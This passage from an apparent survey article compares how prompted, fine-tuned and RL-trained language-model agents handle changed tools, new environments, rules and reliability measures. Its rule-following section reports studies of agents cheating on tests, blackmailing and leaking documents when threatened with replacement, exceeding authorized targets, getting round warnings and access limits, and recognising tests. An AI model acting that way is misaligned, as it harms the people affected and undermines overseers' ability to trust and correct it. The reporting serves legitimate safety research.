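Irrelevant detail cut the prompted agent's success by half, compared with a third for the RL agent and less than a tenth for the fine-tuned one, so the prompted agent was not more robust. Both trained agents stayed well ahead of it after every change in the table. However, the prompted agent was a weak one, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and these results don't show how a current model would do.

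Supervised fine-tuning did much more harm when a familiar tool name became misleading. In one test, the tool get_adult_cost_by_name kept its name, but its description now said that it calculated service fees and must not be used for tickets. A new tool took over its original function. The fine-tuned agent's success fell by half, to about 41%, while the prompted agent's fell from 29% to 21%. The RL agent held up better than the fine-tuned one. All three agents' prompts described both tools correctly, but the fine-tuned agent often did not follow those descriptions.

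The fine-tuned agent's success also fell, to about 45%, when a tool's reply told it to use a different tool, while the prompted agent lost only two or three points. In some episodes the fine-tuned agent treated the reply as a normal result and made up the rest. Lv and colleagues suggest that imitation causes this because every tool call in the demonstrations works, so the agent never has to read a reply to find out whether something went wrong.

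RL has a different weakness, which appears when a task becomes impossible. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the RL agent usually acknowledged the error but invented an answer anyway. All its RL training tasks had solutions, so it had never been rewarded for giving up. It recognized only 0.2% of these tasks as impossible, compared with 12% for the prompted agent.

As a remedy, they altered some of the demonstrations. They renamed tools, inserted unexpected replies followed by the right correction, and added fatal errors followed by a refusal. When these altered demonstrations made up 30% of the training data, the losses from misleading names, redirections and reversed tool order shrank to between 4% and 10% of the original score. The agent also refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks. It still did well when a tool redirected it, so it had not simply learned to refuse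 whenever something went wrong.

### A new environment

Skills transferred much less well between environments than between easy and hard tasks. The table shows how well Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model performed in every environment after training in just one.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 31.2% | 33.6% | 26.6% | 67.0% |
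| WebShop | 86.5% | 33.3% | 40.8% | 24.1% | 79.2% |
| SearchQA | 47.1% | 46.1% | 35.3% | 16.8% | 80.3% |
| TextCraft | 38.3% | 32.2% | 80.9% | 31.5% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| BabyAI | 10.3% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 88.8% |

On average, training added 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Most of the gain in other environments came from BabyAI, and without it the average is under two points. The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the important details.

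The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where success fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent comes to depend on the list of valid actions BabyAI provides at every step, and struggles without it.

A student project at Stanford tested this explanation on the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, training it on BabyAI with and without the list. Success on BabyAI rose from 27% to 32% in both cases. When the students removed the list at test time, the agent trained with it scored 27% and the other 28%, so there was little sign that the first agent had come to depend on the list. On ALFWorld, both agents scored 1.3%, the same as the untrained model.

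This is weak evidence about transfer. The students trained each agent only once. Because 1.3% is one game out of 80, there was almost no room for a drop. They also didn't test WebShop, where the large loss occurred. In Xi and colleagues' results, BabyAI training improved the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15% to 28%. The cause of the larger model's loss is still unknown.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more harm than Xi and colleagues did. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on one of WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld and tested it on the others. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training made the model worse in an environment it had not trained on. After ALFWorld training, for example, its ScienceWorld success fell from 18% to 10%, although both environments involve moving objects around rooms.

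The two studies used different models and environments, which may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also had to give their model some initial training because it scored near zero on WebShop and ScienceWorld, so some of the performance it later lost had only recently been gained in that training.

They found two ways to reduce the damage. One was to add irrelevant text to the observations in half the training episodes, such as a description of a monitor in the ALFWorld kitchen that displays a shopping page. This improved 11 of 15 scores in other environments. After WebShop training, for example, ALFWorld success was 26% with the added text and 17% without it. Training this way might also help with the padded requests that caused trouble for Lv and colleagues' RL agent, though neither team tested that.

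Training a model to reason in writing before each action can help it in a new environment. One model trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop when its training included reasoning and 1% when it didn't. Reasoning made less difference on ALFWorld itself, and in one comparison the agent without it did slightly better. A builder who tests only in the training environment could therefore drop the reasoning to save tokens and not notice that the agent had become worse in other environments.

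### Forgetting

Training an agent in a new environment may also make it worse in one it has already learned. Xi and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The score in the first environment fell by an average of two points during training in the second. WebShop and BabyAI scores barely changed. TextCraft was the most affected, with its score dropping from 80.9% to 71.6% after training on SearchQA.

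Sequential training also slightly lowered average performance in the second environment. In Xi and colleagues' table, it scored higher than training in that environment alone in only five of the 20 pairs and was 2.3 points lower on average, although they describe it as matching or exceeding single-environment training. For example, training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI reached 75.6% on BabyAI, compared with 88.8% for training on BabyAI alone.

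Larger losses appeared in environments the agent had never trained in. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then WebShop scored 49.7% on BabyAI, below the untrained model's 67.0%. Developers who test only in the two training environments would miss this drop.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. They report that the two methods ended with similar performance, but that sequential training led to more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They plot the mixed-training results on a graph without giving exact scores. Mixing is probably safer when all the environments are available from the start, while sequential training is useful when a new one arrives later.

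Supervised fine-tuning before RL can protect some skills at the expense of others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RL on WebShop cut ALFWorld success by 58% in a model without this fine-tuning and by 22% in a model first fine-tuned on episodes from ALFWorld and other environments. The fine-tuning didn't include Sokoban, where RL on WebShop left the first model's score about the same and cut the fine-tuned model's by 36%.

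### Changing the prompt instead

If a tool's name changes, the builder of a prompted agent can edit one line and test the agent again. The harness can also copy tool descriptions from the current documentation automatically. Any examples in the prompt need the new name too, because Verma and colleagues found that agents rely heavily on examples that resemble the task. Retraining a fine-tuned agent takes far more computing. Aissi and colleagues used 17,200 GPU hours for their experiments, though these included many training runs.

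The builder can also edit a trained agent's prompt, but whether the edit works depends on how well the agent still responds to its prompt. Lv and colleagues' results with misleading tool names show that supervised fine-tuning can make an agent less responsive to its prompt.

Editing the prompt is less reliable when the environment contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. The prompted agent in that test had no training on the ticket tools, but it had learned English in pretraining, and the name get_adult_cost_by_name suggests the tool's old purpose. The agent's success rate fell by nearly a third when the tool's description contradicted its name. It called the forbidden tool much less often than the fine-tuned agent did midway through training, so the conflicting information may have caused it more trouble than the name itself.

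Some environments are entirely unfamiliar to the model. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) measures this with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text it receives. Perplexity was far higher than random guessing would give for descriptions of Sokoban, Frozen Lake and Sudoku positions, but much lower for ALFWorld and WebShop.

In the three unfamiliar games, RL slightly raised the success rate of the agent's most probable attempt but lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The agent became a little more reliable at what it could already do but found fewer solutions overall.

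A better description of the environment can help even an agent that needs training. Liu and colleagues got almost no improvement from RL on Sokoban when the prompt showed the puzzle as a grid of symbols. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of the walls, boxes, player and target, training raised success by about 36 points.

| Change | Test | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Give the same tasks in several prompt formats, including one kept out of training | Success falls although the information is the same | Keep the training format, or train with several formats or a contrastive loss |
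| Harder tasks | Train on easy tasks and test on hard ones | Only the easy tasks improve | Add hard tasks to the training set |
| New interface | Rename a tool, give an old name a new purpose, or make a tool fail | The agent calls the old tool, ignores an error or invents a result | Update the tool descriptions, and include altered tools and impossible tasks in training |
| New environment | Test in environments left out of training, before and after training | The agent does worse than the untrained model | Keep written reasoning, add irrelevant text to observations, or train in more environments |
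| Training in a second environment | Test again in the first environment and in some the agent has never trained in | Earlier scores fall | Mix tasks from both environments, and keep a copy of the earlier weights |
| Conflict with pretraining | Use familiar names or objects in unfamiliar ways | The agent follows the usual meaning instead of the description | Choose clearer names, describe the state differently, or train on the new rules |

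## Making the agent follow rules

Completing a task and following rules are different aims, and a method that improves one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. If the user in the mug task adds "never open cabinet 2", even an agent that copes well with unfamiliar kitchens might take a mug from that cabinet, completing the task but breaking the rule. An agent that does nothing would follow the rule but fail the task. A useful test has to measure both, which is why some benchmarks, such as tau-bench, give the agent a company's policies along with a customer's request.

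In symbols, the builder wants the policy with the highest expected reward J(θ) among those for which

P_θ(the agent breaks the rule) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. Neither prompting nor ordinary RL solves this problem directly. For a prompted agent, the goal and the rule are both text in the context, and nothing fixes how much each one counts. In RL the reward fixes that, but only for violations that the checker catches. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, minus a penalty λ for a violation that the checker catches. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success by Δ, and the checker catches a violation with probability q, training favors breaking the rule whenever

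Δ > λ · q.

With Δ = 0.4, λ = 1 and q = 0.3, a violation gains 0.4 in reward and loses 0.3 to penalties on average, so the updates make violations more common and can turn reward hacking into a habit. If the checker never looks at cabinet 2, q is zero, and any gain from a violation has the same effect.

### Points and harm in text games

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player picks actions from a list. The games award points for achievements, and labels on the scenes record deception, injury, attempts to gain power and other harms. The benchmark therefore measures both an agent's score and the harm it does in the same episode.

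"Do the Rewards Justify the Means?" compared agents trained with reinforcement learning to collect points in text-based games with language models, including GPT-4, that were prompted to play without further training. The trained agents tended to do more harm. Moral instructions in the prompt made the language models less harmful but usually lowered their scores. Steering the trained agents away from actions that a second model judged immoral also reduced harm.

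*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes the main finding as agents often choosing deceptive, power-seeking or harmful actions to maximize reward. The inequality predicts this for RL when λ is zero, since the games' points carried no penalty for harm. The experiment is less informative about prompting and training in general, because GPT-4 was a far larger model that OpenAI had already trained to avoid harmful output, while the RL agents learned to act from the score alone.

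### Changing only the instruction

Changing only the wording of an instruction, while keeping the model and task fixed, is a cleaner way to measure its effect. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming tasks that no agent can complete honestly. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a function's description might imply that the answer is 2, while the test requires 3. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

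The study compared four prompts, all of which banned changing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass every test, and the next one dropped that request. The strictest told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the fault, and not shape its code to fit the test. On the simpler of the two task sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable tasks.

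The looser prompts banned one way of cheating, and OpenAI's models often obeyed the ban but cheated in another way. A builder who writes a rule against a particular act should therefore also state the rule's purpose.

On the harder task set, which uses real software projects with many files, changing the prompt's wording reduced cheating much less. Replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the agent flag a faulty task for a person and end the episode helped more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. A prohibition seems to work better when the agent has an alternative. In the mug task, the user could add "if you can't find a mug anywhere else, stop and ask me".

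Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* tested prohibitions under much stronger pressure. The prompt gave a model a goal, such as serving American interests. The model then read a fictional company's emails, including news that a new model with opposing goals would replace it that day. In one scenario it could blackmail the executive responsible, and in another it could leak confidential documents to a competitor. Anthropic then added prohibitions against endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage, and disclosing confidential information. Across 100 runs of each version, the prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

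The models understood the situation when they broke the rules. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that an act was wrong but argued that the goal mattered more. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a scale for rating such reasoning, which covers looking for an exception to a rule and arguing that high stakes justify breaking it. In the paper's low-pressure control case, the agent refused to break the rule.

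The goal's wording also had a large effect. In a version of the leak scenario without the threat of replacement, Opus 4 leaked documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Builders may therefore control an agent better by writing a limit into its goal than by adding it as a separate instruction.

Anthropic designed these scenarios so that the model had no harmless way to reach its goal, and revised them repeatedly to bring out bad behavior, so the percentages don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such cases in real deployments. Opus 4 may also have treated some scenarios as tests. When prompted to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded it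 was being tested.

*From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a forum post, extends the experiment to 22 models. The table shows how often some of them used blackmail with the ordinary prompt alone and with a safety instruction added.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
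| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The same instruction nearly solved the problem for one model but had no effect on another. Its effect also depended on the temptation. With the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro still blackmailed in most runs, but its leak rate fell from 54% to 12%. The models in the last row stayed at 0–1% even when they were told that all strategies were acceptable, so whatever restrains them must be in the weights. However, these rates may make the models look safer than they are, because Sonnet 4.6 openly identified the scenario as a test.

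### Rules in a long context

An agent can also become less likely to follow a rule because of the text that comes after it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a scripted debugging session with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The context also included 20 extra tool descriptions totaling about 10,000 tokens.

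Mistral Large 3 followed a rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with results for each rule showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The amount of text in the context, rather than the number of turns alone, predicted failure. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already dropped too far.

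Agents may keep serious prohibitions better than this. Developers train models not to leak passwords, but they don't train them to avoid bullet points, and the final request was for a long incident report, where bullet points come naturally. The models also read the rules from a file partway through the session, and they might follow a rule in the system prompt more reliably. Still, an easy remedy is to have the harness repeat the important prohibitions next to each new observation. It should also check for the forbidden act directly, because a reply can meet every requirement and still break a prohibition.

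### Rules in a team of agents

Agents that share a task can each fail to take responsibility for a rule that one agent working alone would follow. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. The others cost $500 each, so the average is at least $1,445.

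The study compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

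Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team's instructions and structure, with all weights frozen. The table shows how much some of these changes improved on the plain team in the sepsis task, across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, percentage points | Share of gain explained |
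|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one coder whose instructions made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable approach on both tasks. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did reviews, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

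The likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility. A coder in charge of one module often never ran the finished program, and if it found missed patients, it was less likely to act. The document worked differently, apparently by making the agents more cautious in general. The model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its labels. The behaviors also explained less of the gap on the news task. Developers could still easily try giving one agent the job of checking the rule and the authority to fix what it finds.

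### Training a limit in

Training can change how a model weighs a rule against a goal before anyone writes a prompt. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic did this after the blackmail results. They concluded that training had not rewarded blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had been ordinary chat without tools, which left a gap in how the model behaved as an agent.

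They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant facing a similar dilemma behaved well. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, which led the model to discuss its ethical reasons. They removed those instructions before training on the transcripts, and the rate fell to about 3%. In effect, they used a prompt to produce better behavior and then trained the model to behave that way without it.

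Both sets of transcripts closely resembled the tests, so a low score might mean only that the model had learned to handle those tests. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice produced the same improvement with far less data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

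In OpenAI's security test, the agent has to infer the limit of what it may attack. The system surrounding the exercise contains an easier target that the agent has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 55.4% with maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs at that setting, so it usually failed the task but stayed within its limits.

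OpenAI penalized Astra for cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks but did not train it on copies of this test. The result suggests that this training also improved Astra's behavior on the test. But Astra and Sol differ in many other ways, and the test covers only two planted targets. METR, which evaluates AI models, also detected cheating by Sol, and more of it than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. It noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect cheating rates.

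Astra did not behave as well in other tests. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Astra looked for another way to finish it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73.

The next version was worse, at least by OpenAI's standards. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI held the model back because it fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites press reports that it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Developers had expected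 it to be better at working without human help. A limit that holds in one model may not hold after the next round of training, so every new version needs the same tests again.

### Written rules and trained limits compared

OpenAI also measured what a written rule adds to a limit learned in training. Its confirmation policy consists of instructions on when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often agents caused harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces designed to make mistakes likely.

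| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any harmful outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, but Astra did better without it than Sol did with it. The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorized transactions, but OpenAI had trained Astra to follow this policy, so the last column reflects training as well as prompting.

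Written rules are easier to inspect than trained limits. Anyone with access to the prompt can read a rule, spot ambiguities and compare it with what the agent did. A trained limit is spread across the weights, so people can find it only by testing the model. Developers publish documents describing the conduct they train for, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but these don't show how the trained model behaves. A readable rule can also give false confidence, since Opus 4 leaked documents in three-quarters of runs despite a plain instruction not to.

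Written rules are also much faster to correct. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An edit like this covers only the case that somebody foresaw, but fixing the same fault through training would take new data, a training run and another full set of tests. Someone building an agent on another developer's model may also have to wait for that developer to retrain it.

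Good training seems to hold up better under pressure than prompting does. An instruction that cut GPT-5's cheating to 1% on short tasks left the rate at 54% on hard ones, whereas the latest Claude and GPT models refused to blackmail under every instruction in the 22-model comparison. However, models increasingly recognize tests, which weakens this evidence. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in these tests provide little evidence about how well aligned it is.

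### Limits outside the model

The harness can enforce an exact rule without relying on the model, for example by rejecting "open cabinet 2" before the command reaches the simulator. Such limits can also hurt performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their coding agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored performance and prevented tampering, but it did not stop other kinds of cheating.

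A second model can apply rules that are too vague for a simple filter. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a second model checks certain commands before they run. On OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark, Auto-review cut Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%.

In robotics, an outside check can be much more effective than a written rule. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 32 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with an obstacle that the prompt told it not to touch. Astra completed the task in half of its attempts but left the obstacle undisturbed in only about a third, even though its reasoning showed that it had noticed it.

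Their harness keeps the obstacle's position outside the model's context, so the rule can't fade as the context grows. For each stage of a task, it works as follows:

1. A segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
2. The agent proposes a route to the target as a series of points.
3. A program outside the language model checks whether the gripper, or anything it is holding, would enter the obstacle's box. If so, the agent has to plan again.
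4. The arm follows the approved route, and stops for a new plan if it gets stuck or comes closer to the obstacle than expected.
5. Before the arm grasps or releases an object, the harness checks for an obstacle beside it and chooses a direction of approach that keeps clear.

With this harness, the robot left the obstacle undisturbed in 91.9% of attempts, and task success rose to 81.2%. Enforcing the rule therefore did not reduce task success, though some of the improvement probably comes from better planning tools rather than enforcement. The boxes are only approximate, which may account for some of the remaining collisions. This kind of check also works only for rules that a program can measure, such as "don't touch the bottle." A rule like "don't get in the cook's way" takes judgment, so the builder still depends on the prompt and the model's training to get the agent to follow it.

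## Measuring reliability and comparing fairly

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable, so its builder needs another measure as well. Suppose an online shop's agent handles 90% of customer requests correctly. If it always fails on the same tenth, such as requests involving two orders at once, the shop can send those to a person. If it fails one time in ten on every kind of request, the shop can't leave any of them to the agent unchecked.

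### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Both of the usual measures involve running the agent k times on the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark reports the average over its tasks. For the two cases at the shop, eight attempts per task give very different results:

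| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9^8. These agents are the two extremes, because for any agent with an average success rate of m, pass^k lies between m^k and m, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

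pass@k is useful when something can recognize a correct result, as tests can for a computer program, because the builder can then discard the failures. A customer sees only one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant to a help desk. A change that improves one measure can make the other worse. RL on unfamiliar games, for example, made agents slightly more reliable on their most probable attempt but lowered pass@k.

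In practice nobody knows p. The builder runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and estimates pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Similarly, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts. Of the 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, nine leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8, the probability that eight attempts all succeed, is 9/45, or 20%. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, the correct value is 43%. Such an agent also succeeds in all ten attempts 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and over many sets of ten attempts the estimates average 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 55% on average, which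 is too high. The estimate for a single task is very noisy, so it is useful mainly as part of an average over many tasks.

pass^k also depends on what changes between attempts. If the model always picks its most probable output and the environment has no randomness, all k attempts will be identical, so pass^k will equal the ordinary success rate even if small changes could easily make the agent fail.

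### tau-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent receives a company's policies, along with tools for reading and changing its database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The customer's wording varies between attempts, but the correct outcome stays the same.

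The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks and 35% at the 50 airline tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Yao and colleagues read one attempt at each retail task and found 40 failures. Four came from mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's script, which they then fixed. In over half of the remaining 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or told the customer something wrong or incomplete. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action, often because it misunderstood a rule. In most of the others, it completed only part of the request.

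A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent follows the written policies. Deleting the policies from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its success on retail tasks by only four points, because common sense was usually enough. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success fell from 33% to 11%. The scoring also misses some violations. If an agent returns an item without asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy, but the database may still end in the correct state.

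Researchers still use tau-bench to study consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as well suited to this because errors have time to accumulate in its long conversations. *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, also reports pass^k on tau-trait, an extension of tau-bench with 218 tasks, simulated customers with different personas, and two new domains, telecom and telehealth. The new domains contain only 18 and 20 tasks, so one task can change a domain's score by five points or more.

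Average scores on tool-use benchmarks are now much higher than GPT-4o's were on tau-bench. On MCP Atlas, a different test that uses real tools, Scale Labs lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the differences could be due to chance. An average of 88.1% is compatible with a pass^8 between 36% and 88%, so a company that needs consistent results still has to run each task several times.

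### Early attempts at NetHack

The NetHack results include both single wins and large batches of games, so they show how little one success can establish. To win, or "ascend", a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon of about 50 levels, bring it back to the surface and offer it to a god. Death ends the game for good, and each new game generates a different dungeon from a number called a seed.

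*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes NetPlay, a zero-shot agent in which GPT-4 Turbo chose from hand-written skills, such as exploring the current level or picking up an item. To measure what the model contributed, the team also built an agent that chose between the same kind of skills using seven simple rules.

Over 20 games, NetPlay on average scored 285 points and reached dungeon level 2.6. The seven rules averaged 250 points over 100 games. The evidence doesn't show that NetPlay did better, although Jeurissen and colleagues describe the result as a small win for it. They label their spreads as standard errors, but one is larger than its average score, which is impossible when scores can't be negative. If the figures are standard deviations, NetPlay's 35-point lead has a standard error of about 52.

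NetPlay did better with precise instructions. When asked to hit a statue with a wand, it succeeded in one of five attempts, usually failing because it stood on top of the statue. When instructed to stand beside the statue and aim at it, it succeeded in all five. Five successes in five attempts are still limited evidence, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 48% to 100%.

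*BALROG* compared models on NetHack and five other sets of games, giving every model the same general prompt and the 16 most recent observations. It scored each model's progress from 0 to 100. The software keeps the model separate from the prompting strategy, so researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. The number of runs per task ranged from 5 to 25.

The best model on NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page gives standard errors over five games of 0.40 for o1-preview and 0.37 for GPT-4o, whose average was also 0.37%. The mean and standard error can be equal only if the model made progress in one game and none in the other four. The same is true of Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.35 ± 0.35, so GPT-4o ranks above it on the basis of one game for each model.

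Even under identical conditions, a score can reflect something other than skill. Gemini models scored zero on BALROG's TextWorld games because Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. These zeros lowered the models' overall averages but didn't measure how well they could play.

### One win in three games

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*) believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Kenny had expected success to depend on a carefully handcrafted harness, but Astra wrote its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness adds some structure to the terminal text, lets the agent send several actions at once, handles tedious work with code, and stores the agent's memory in files. Astra came close to winning its first game and won its third.

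A naive estimate of Astra's win rate is one in three, but the uncertainty is enormous. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes win rates that would make the observed result too surprising. Since play stopped at the first win, the relevant quantity is how many games that win took. The lower limit is the win rate p at which an agent would win within three games only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.8%.

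The upper limit is the win rate at which an agent would lose its first two games only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 84%.

The interval therefore runs from about 1% to 84%. If Kenny had planned exactly three games and Astra had won one, the upper limit would have been 91%, because that result could also come from a win followed by two losses. The calculation assumes Astra had the same chance of winning every game. If Astra improved its harness or notes after a loss, there was no single win rate to estimate.

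The result is strong evidence that a prompted model can win NetHack, but it provides little information about how often. To raise the lower limit on its win rate to 90%, Astra would have to win 36 games out of 36. Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, so its win rate with other characters could be lower.

### Rules, training and search

Agents other than prompted models also struggled with NetHack. Autoascend, which won a 2021 competition, used a large set of hand-written rules. Rule-based agents took all the top places in that competition, ahead of agents that used machine learning. In Jeurissen and colleagues' 100 games, autoascend averaged about 11,300 points, roughly 40 times NetPlay's score, but reached only dungeon level 4 on average.

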